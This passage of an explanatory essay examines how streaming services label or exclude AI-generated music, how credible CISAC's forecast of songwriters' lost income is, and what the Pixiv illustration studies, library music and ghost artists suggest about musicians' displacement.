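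Even with a perfect detector, platforms and charts would have to decide how much AI use is enough to tag or exclude a song. A songwriter might write her own lyrics, sing the chorus and generate everything else. Deezer should not tag her song, because it tags only fully AI-generated tracks. Bandcamp would probably ban it, since AI made a substantial part. The Swedish chart would have to decide whether the song was "mainly" AI-generated, and the answer could depend on whether it counted minutes of audio or considered who made the important decisions. Jacub's producers made a similar argument about their song, but it still lost its place on the chart.

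Duboff has objected to a "false binary" in which a song must be entirely AI or not AI at all, and TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) reports that he still considered the line difficult to draw in July 2026. Detailed credits describe mixed songs much better than a single label does. But services should still act in clear cases, such as a fully generated album by a singer who does not exist, wherever the line for AI-assisted music falls.

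AI companies and their users can also argue that listeners chose this music. Swedes put Jacub's song at the top of Spotify's list by playing it, so a chart that leaves it out is a less accurate record of what they played. IFPI Sweden represents record companies, which have an interest in keeping competitors off the chart. Its best defence for excluding the song is that a chart also promotes the songs on it, and radio stations and playlist editors use it to decide what to play next. The compilers could address both concerns by labelling AI songs on the chart or by publishing a separate chart for them.

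Deezer's search filter respects choice better than a ban, because listeners who dislike AI music can avoid it without deciding for anyone else. Spotify's exception for people who follow an AI act respects choice only partly, because someone who would love Xania Monet has to hear of her elsewhere first. A switch to include or exclude AI acts from recommendations would let listeners choose and show how many of them care.

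The case is strongest for labeling AI music and limiting mass uploads, because these measures address deception and spam with little burden on honest musicians. Leaving invented singers out of recommendations is reasonable for a service that wants to support people's careers, if it admits its mistakes quickly. Deleting everything a detector flags is harder to defend, especially when listeners who want to avoid AI music can use another service's label and filter.

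### How exclusion changes the evidence

These rules will make it harder to measure demand for AI music. If Spotify stops recommending AI acts and their plays fall by half, listeners may not have lost interest, because some would have enjoyed songs that Spotify no longer suggests. Deezer's figures have had the same problem since 2025.

Wu and colleagues' Spotify data end in May 2026, before the badge was introduced. But McNeal reports that Spotify changed its recommendations several times in the six months before October to favour human artists, and the first changes may fall within the last weeks of the data. Later studies will have to account for the changes and the badge. The exclusion could also help a musician even as AI companies cite the low share of plays as proof that their songs never threatened her.

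Spotify could use the badge's introduction to estimate how much listening to the badged acts had depended on recommendations. It began with acts above a certain audience size, so acts just above and just below that size were probably similar until September. If only those just above then lost most of their plays, the difference between the groups would measure that dependence. Spotify could then check whether the badged acts' listeners moved to human musicians or simply listened less. Outside researchers cannot compare the two groups because Spotify has not published the threshold.

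## Forecasts and estimates of musicians' lost income

The most quoted forecast is that songwriters and composers will lose nearly a quarter of their income to AI by 2028. The consultancy PMP Strategy produced it for CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies. AI songs earned about 0.3% of Spotify's payouts in early 2026. Most of the forecast loss is outside music streaming, which partly explains the gap between the two figures.

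### How PMP Strategy arrived at 24%

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) projected that without generative AI, the money collecting societies gather for songwriters, composers and publishers would grow from €10 billion in 2023 to €16 billion in 2028. It then divided this income by source and estimated how much AI music would take from each, which came to a total loss of about €4 billion, or 24%.

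The table applies PMP's rates to the societies' 2025 income, which Schlinger (2026) reported in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*. It leaves out discs and other small sources.

| Source of income | Collected in 2025 | PMP's loss rate for 2028 | Loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | €6.57 billion | 30% | €1.97 billion |
| Live and background | €3.87 billion | 22% | €0.85 billion |
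| TV and radio | €3.31 billion | 22% | €0.73 billion |
| Together | €13.75 billion | 26% | €3.55 billion |

The result depends almost entirely on the rates. If AI took 10% of digital income instead of 30%, the total loss would fall from 26% to 16%.

PMP had no data on customers who had switched to AI music, so it estimated the rates from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. It spoke to about 50 people from the music and audiovisual industries between July and September 2024, only months after Suno and Udio had reached a wide audience. PMP supports each rate with a list of likely uses, such as AI music in shops or low-budget television. One rate covers both concerts and background music, but PMP's explanation mentions only stores, malls and restaurants.

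CISAC paid for the work, and its staff and member societies helped build and check the assumptions. The societies want AI companies to buy licences, so a large forecast loss is useful to them. PMP describes its view as independent and warns that some assumptions may turn out wrong. But few of the people who checked the rates had a reason to object if they were too high.

The 24% is also easy to misread because it compares PMP's forecast for 2028 with a hypothetical 2028 without AI, not with present income. After a €4 billion loss, creators would still collect about €12 billion, a fifth more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. PMP wrote that the money was "at risk" under current conditions, in which AI companies mostly paid creators nothing. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) presented the forecast as the first global study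 "measuring" AI's economic impact, and a later CISAC publication described AI as "slashing creator revenues by 24%".

Goldmedia, another consultancy, made a similar forecast for the collecting societies GEMA and Sacem, covering damage in Germany and France up to 2028. It adds little independent support, since those societies have the same interest in the result as CISAC.

### The forecast against the figures for 2025 and 2026

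PMP's streaming forecast has already proved far too high. It assumed that AI music had 1% of streaming revenue in 2023 and would have roughly 5% in 2025 and 20% in 2028. Wu and colleagues estimated 0.3% for Spotify in 2026, which is below PMP's figure for 2023. AI's share would have to double every four or five months to reach 20% by the middle of 2028, but several services are removing AI tracks or keeping them out of recommendations.

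PMP was closer on the income of AI companies. It expected song generators for the general public to earn about €2 billion in 2028, with the whole market for AI music tools doubling each year. At that rate, song generators would earn about €500 million in 2026, and Suno alone passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026. Spending on song generators is close to what PMP expected, but the songs get very few plays from people other than their makers.

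However, music streaming accounts for only €0.9 billion of the forecast €4 billion loss. Even if AI took nothing from streaming, PMP's other assumptions would still have creators losing about €3 billion from music in online videos, television, games and public places, where nobody publishes a count of AI tracks. PMP's experts overestimated AI in the one market that outsiders can check. That is a reason to distrust their other guesses, but it does not disprove them.

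The societies' total income has kept growing. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports* gives €12.59 billion for music in 2024. In 2025 the total for all the arts rose by 11.3% to about €15.5 billion, but Schlinger reports that some 52% of the increase came from a new member, the American Mechanical Licensing Collective. Without it, the total would have grown by about 5.4%. Digital music income rose by 27.9%, or by roughly 12% excluding the new member. AI is unlikely to have taken much yet from digital music income, which PMP expected to suffer most.

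Income has grown more slowly than in PMP's no-AI projection, which requires almost 10% a year. From 2023 to 2025, it grew by about 13% without the new member, while the projection implies 21%. This shortfall isn't good evidence for the forecast, because AI's share of streaming is far too small to explain it and the no-AI projection was itself a guess. Only the growth rates are comparable, since PMP's starting figure doesn't match CISAC's later reports, which imply that music brought in €11.7 billion in 2023.

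Music In Africa's *Sacem distributes $1.69bn in 2025 as digital growth surpasses France* reports that income in 2025 rose by 6% at the American collecting society ASCAP but by only 0.4% at its German counterpart, GEMA, less than inflation. Sacem's *2025 Results* (2026) describes collections within France as generally stable and reports a 13% rise in those from abroad. Electron Libre's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide revenue from recorded music at $31.7 billion in 2025, after eleven years of growth.

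Sacem paid €1.5 billion to 663,000 artists and publishers, an average of under €2,300 each. A few successful writers could account for all the growth in total payments while most writers earn less than before.

### What happened to illustrators on Pixiv

The best measurement of displacement in these neighbouring arts comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. Comic characters have to look the same in every panel, and the generator could not reliably keep a character's appearance consistent.

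Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this contrast to separate the effect of AI from other changes on the site. They attributed to AI only the part of the illustrators' decline that comic artists did not share. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it could also test for market dilution by comparing piano music with rock.

The researchers applied it to about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Their equation is

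log(expected posts) = β × (illustrator, after launch) + artist effect + subject-and-month effect.

The artist effect accounts for some people always posting more than others. The subject-and-month effect accounts for changes in a subject's popularity, such as when a new Pokémon series comes out. The estimate of β was −0.107, which means illustrators posted 10.1% less than they otherwise would have (e^−0.107 = 0.899).

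Artists who regularly linked to sites selling their work posted 14.3% less, compared with 9.4% less for other artists. The most prolific 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less, while the least prolific half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they could not observe whether it did.

Viewers' attention fell by more than the number of posts. Each illustration received about 30% fewer bookmarks (saves by viewers) than it would have if illustrations had followed the same trend as comics. The loss was greatest for subjects with many AI pictures. If monthly AI posts on a subject equalled half the number of illustrations before the launch, the estimates imply 45% fewer bookmarks than on a subject with no AI posts. The same comparison shows only 7% fewer uploads by artists, and the evidence for that drop is weak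 (p = 0.075).

Some of these estimates could be too high. If viewers moved from illustrations to comics, the method would count the comics' gain as part of the illustrators' loss. Bookmarks for the two groups had also begun to diverge two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair. But comic artists also faced some AI competition, which would make the estimates too low. The data cover only six months after the launch and do not include incomes.

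*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier description of the same site, concluded that AI could not compete with top human artists but that amateurs might suffer. Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their top 1% are the artists who post most often, not necessarily the most admired.

In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) estimated a larger fall, of 21%, among digital artists on DeviantArt, a similar American site. DeviantArt introduced its image generator at the same time as it began adding artists' work to training data by default, so some artists may have stopped posting to keep their pictures out of the data rather than because they had lost viewers.

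#### How much carries over to music

Illustrators' losses of 10% or 30% are a poor basis for predicting what musicians will lose. On Pixiv, AI illustrations were almost as popular as human ones, averaging 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for human illustrations. But AI music makes up a large share of new releases on Spotify and receives a tiny share of payouts, so it can't have taken nearly as much attention.

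The pattern of losses among illustrators is more useful than the percentages. Illustrators lost the most attention where AI pictures were most common, and those who sold their work reduced their output the most. If music followed the same pattern, people who make study music or short tracks for online videos would suffer severe losses, while the average loss across all musicians would be too small to notice.

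No study yet appears to have measured AI's causal effect on musicians' plays or incomes. The earlier research that Kim and colleagues discuss concerns photographs, digital art and books. For music, there are counts of AI tracks and forecasts of losses, but no published study compares musicians who faced heavy AI competition with similar musicians who did not.

### Pay and jobs in the arts

Wage data show no collapse in artists' pay. After late 2022, earnings in artistic occupations whose tasks language models could do or assist kept pace with earnings in less exposed ones. Employment may have grown more slowly in the exposed occupations, but the estimates are too unstable to confirm this. Working hours changed more clearly than pay, possibly because people were trying new tools and going through more drafts. Artists who used AI used it mostly for ideas, drafting and routine tasks.

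This is mild evidence against a sudden disaster for artists in general, but it is of little use for judging the effects of music generators. A language model can write lyrics but cannot record a song, and Suno and Udio became popular more than a year after the start of the period studied. Average pay can also stay the same while work disappears. A composer who loses half her commissions and teaches instead still has earnings, and one who leaves music no longer counts as a musician.

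### Advertisements, games and recording sessions

PMP Strategy expected AI to take about 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028. These libraries license ready-made tracks to companies for videos, broadcasts and games. A company that needs thirty seconds of cheerful music for an advertisement has no loyalty to a particular singer. PMP Strategy also expected low-budget productions to replace their composers with AI, while expensive films and games would still hire famous ones.

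Prices in part of this market were falling before Suno existed. Meta has offered free music for social media posts since 2017, and TikTok bought an AI music company, Jukedeck, in 2019. Composers who sold tracks to video makers may have lost those customers to free human-made music before AI-generated music became a competitor.

The 60% figure is a fear, or at best an informed guess. Reported losses are much harder to find. Collecting societies' income from TV and radio fell by about 3% in 2025, but the simplest explanation is that audiences are leaving broadcasters for streaming services. This income also rose and fell before AI music was common, since CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) describes 2024 as a return to growth. Income from live and background music rose by 7.7% in 2025, though concerts could account for all of the increase.

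Societies' totals may not show losses to AI in broadcasting, because many broadcasters pay one fee for everything they play. Suppose a broadcaster pays €1 million a year and uses 100,000 minutes of music, so each minute earns €10. Library composers supply 30,000 of those minutes and receive €300,000. If the broadcaster then replaces 20,000 minutes of library music with AI tracks that earn no royalties, the same €1 million is divided among the other 80,000 minutes, at €12.50 each.

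| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Library composers | €300,000 | €125,000 |
| Everyone else | €700,000 | €875,000 |
| Society's total | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

The library composers lose more than half their income from this broadcaster, other songwriters gain, and the society reports no change in the total. The total would fall only when the broadcaster used the AI music to negotiate a lower fee. A society could detect the loss earlier by publishing library composers' payments separately.

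Company accounts can mislead in a similar way. PMP expected music libraries to generate tracks themselves to enlarge their catalogues and cut prices. A library that did this could report steady sales after it stopped paying composers.

The losses of session musicians, who play on other people's recordings, are the hardest to estimate. They usually earn a fee for each session, which does not pass through the societies whose income PMP studied. A songwriter who generates a string section instead of hiring four players makes an AI-assisted track, which Deezer does not tag and PMP left out of its calculation of losses. The players could therefore lose a lot of work without affecting any of the figures in the dispute. AI-assisted recordings do not always replace other musicians, though, and Randy Travis's team still needed another singer to make his.

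The most direct way to find these losses would be a survey asking musicians how many commissions and sessions they had in 2023 and in 2026, what the work paid, and whether any client gave AI as the reason for not hiring them. Asking musicians whether AI threatens them mainly measures worry, as does Deezer's poll of the public. The survey would also have to include musicians who had quit, because a survey of current members would miss the people who lost most.

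### The ghost artists on Spotify's playlists

Cheap background music was displacing musicians on Spotify before AI songs were good enough to do it. The journalist Liz Pelly reported that production companies supplied tracks by "ghost artists" on terms favourable to Spotify, under a programme called Perfect Fit Content. The companies often paid the musicians who recorded the tracks a flat fee and kept the rights.

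This could affect a lot of listening. PMP counted 41 mood or activity playlists among Spotify's 100 most followed in 2024, including "Coffee Table Jazz" and "Intense Studying", with about two million followers each. People usually put on such a playlist without choosing the individual tracks, so whoever compiles it decides which musicians earn money from it.

Suppose a jazz playlist gets 10 million plays a month. At a little under 0.3 cents a play, its tracks earn about $28,000 a month, or $330,000 a year. If the streaming service replaces them all with 100 commissioned tracks, and a production company pays musicians $500 for each, those musicians receive $50,000 in total, paid once. The jazz musicians whose tracks were replaced lose $330,000 in the first year. Production companies and the service keep most of the difference.

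An AI version of the same playlist would also remove the $50,000. At 50 cents each, 100 generated tracks would cost $50. Musicians who accepted flat fees for background music would then lose that work to even cheaper generated tracks.

The ghost artists show that musicians can be replaced even if listeners don't prefer the replacement or notice it. But nobody has published how much income the original musicians lost, so the case can't be used to estimate losses.

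### What buyers gain and composers lose

AI companies can reply that cheaper music benefits everyone who needs some. Suppose a baker wants a tune for an advertisement. A composer would charge $200 for a day's work, and she could otherwise earn $150 that day by teaching. An AI tune that suits the baker just as well costs $10. If he uses it, he saves $190 and the composer, who teaches instead, earns $50 less, so together they gain $140.

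If the composer finds no teaching work, she loses the full $200. Together they are then $10 worse off in money, although she has a free day. The benefit to society therefore depends partly on whether displaced musicians find other paid work, and a composer with years of specialised training may not find any that pays as well.

Some buyers of AI-generated music would never have hired a musician. A student with $40 to spend on music for a short film gains from a $10 AI-generated tune, and no musician loses a fee. These new uses are the strongest part of the AI companies' case. Something similar happened on a Chinese platform for commissioned art, where prices for anime-style pictures fell sharply after a powerful image generator leaked, but the number of orders rose.

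The argument is much weaker for streaming. A Spotify subscriber pays the same fee whether she plays AI songs or human ones, so she saves nothing. She gains only if she likes the AI songs better, or finds something in them that no musician was offering. If she doesn't notice the difference, royalties move from musicians to the people who upload AI songs, and listeners gain nothing.

Composers are left poorer even when buyers gain more than composers lose. Buyers could in principle compensate them and still be better off, but a baker who saves $190 sends none of it to the composer he would have hired. Licence fees from AI companies might replace some of the lost income, but they go to the owners of the training music, who may not be the people losing commissions.

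### Would people make less music?

If AI lowers musicians' earnings, listeners could eventually lose too, because musicians might release fewer good songs.

Human artists posted less on Pixiv and DeviantArt after image generators arrived, which gives this concern some support. Deezer's upload counts are evidence against it, since they show no clear fall in human releases so far.

Many musicians do not release songs for the money. Most recent human tracks on Spotify have almost no plays, and their makers are unlikely to have expected to earn a living from them. A small cut in royalties that are already close to zero will not stop them from releasing music. Listeners would also barely notice if a tenth of these rarely played songs disappeared.

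Professional work depends more on income than amateur work does. A teenager can record a song at home for free, but an album with a string orchestra needs players who have practised for years and expect to be paid. Commercial illustrators on Pixiv reduced their output by about 1.5 times as much as other illustrators there did. If musicians respond in the same way, the number of new songs could stay high while fewer of them come from people who can afford to make music full-time.

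Dull paid work also supports more ambitious music. A composer may write library tracks in the morning to pay for the album she works on in the afternoon, and a session guitarist learns by playing on other people's songs. If AI replaces this work, the album becomes harder to finance even though no listener prefers an AI version of it. Björn Ulvaeus, the Abba songwriter and CISAC president, writes in the foreword to CISAC's 2026 report, quoted by Schlinger, that starting and sustaining a creative career is far harder now than when he began. He doesn't blame AI alone, and streaming had changed songwriters' incomes long before Suno launched.

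Lin points out that when artists publish less, other artists have less to learn from and AI developers have less to train on. But no single AI company has much reason to protect the supply of new music, since it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit.

AI music's effect on careers could take years to appear in total income or upload counts, because established songwriters keep earning from old songs while fewer newcomers replace them. Collecting societies could look for it sooner by reporting each year how many members earned their first €1,000, and whether that number is falling faster among library composers than among songwriters with their own fans.
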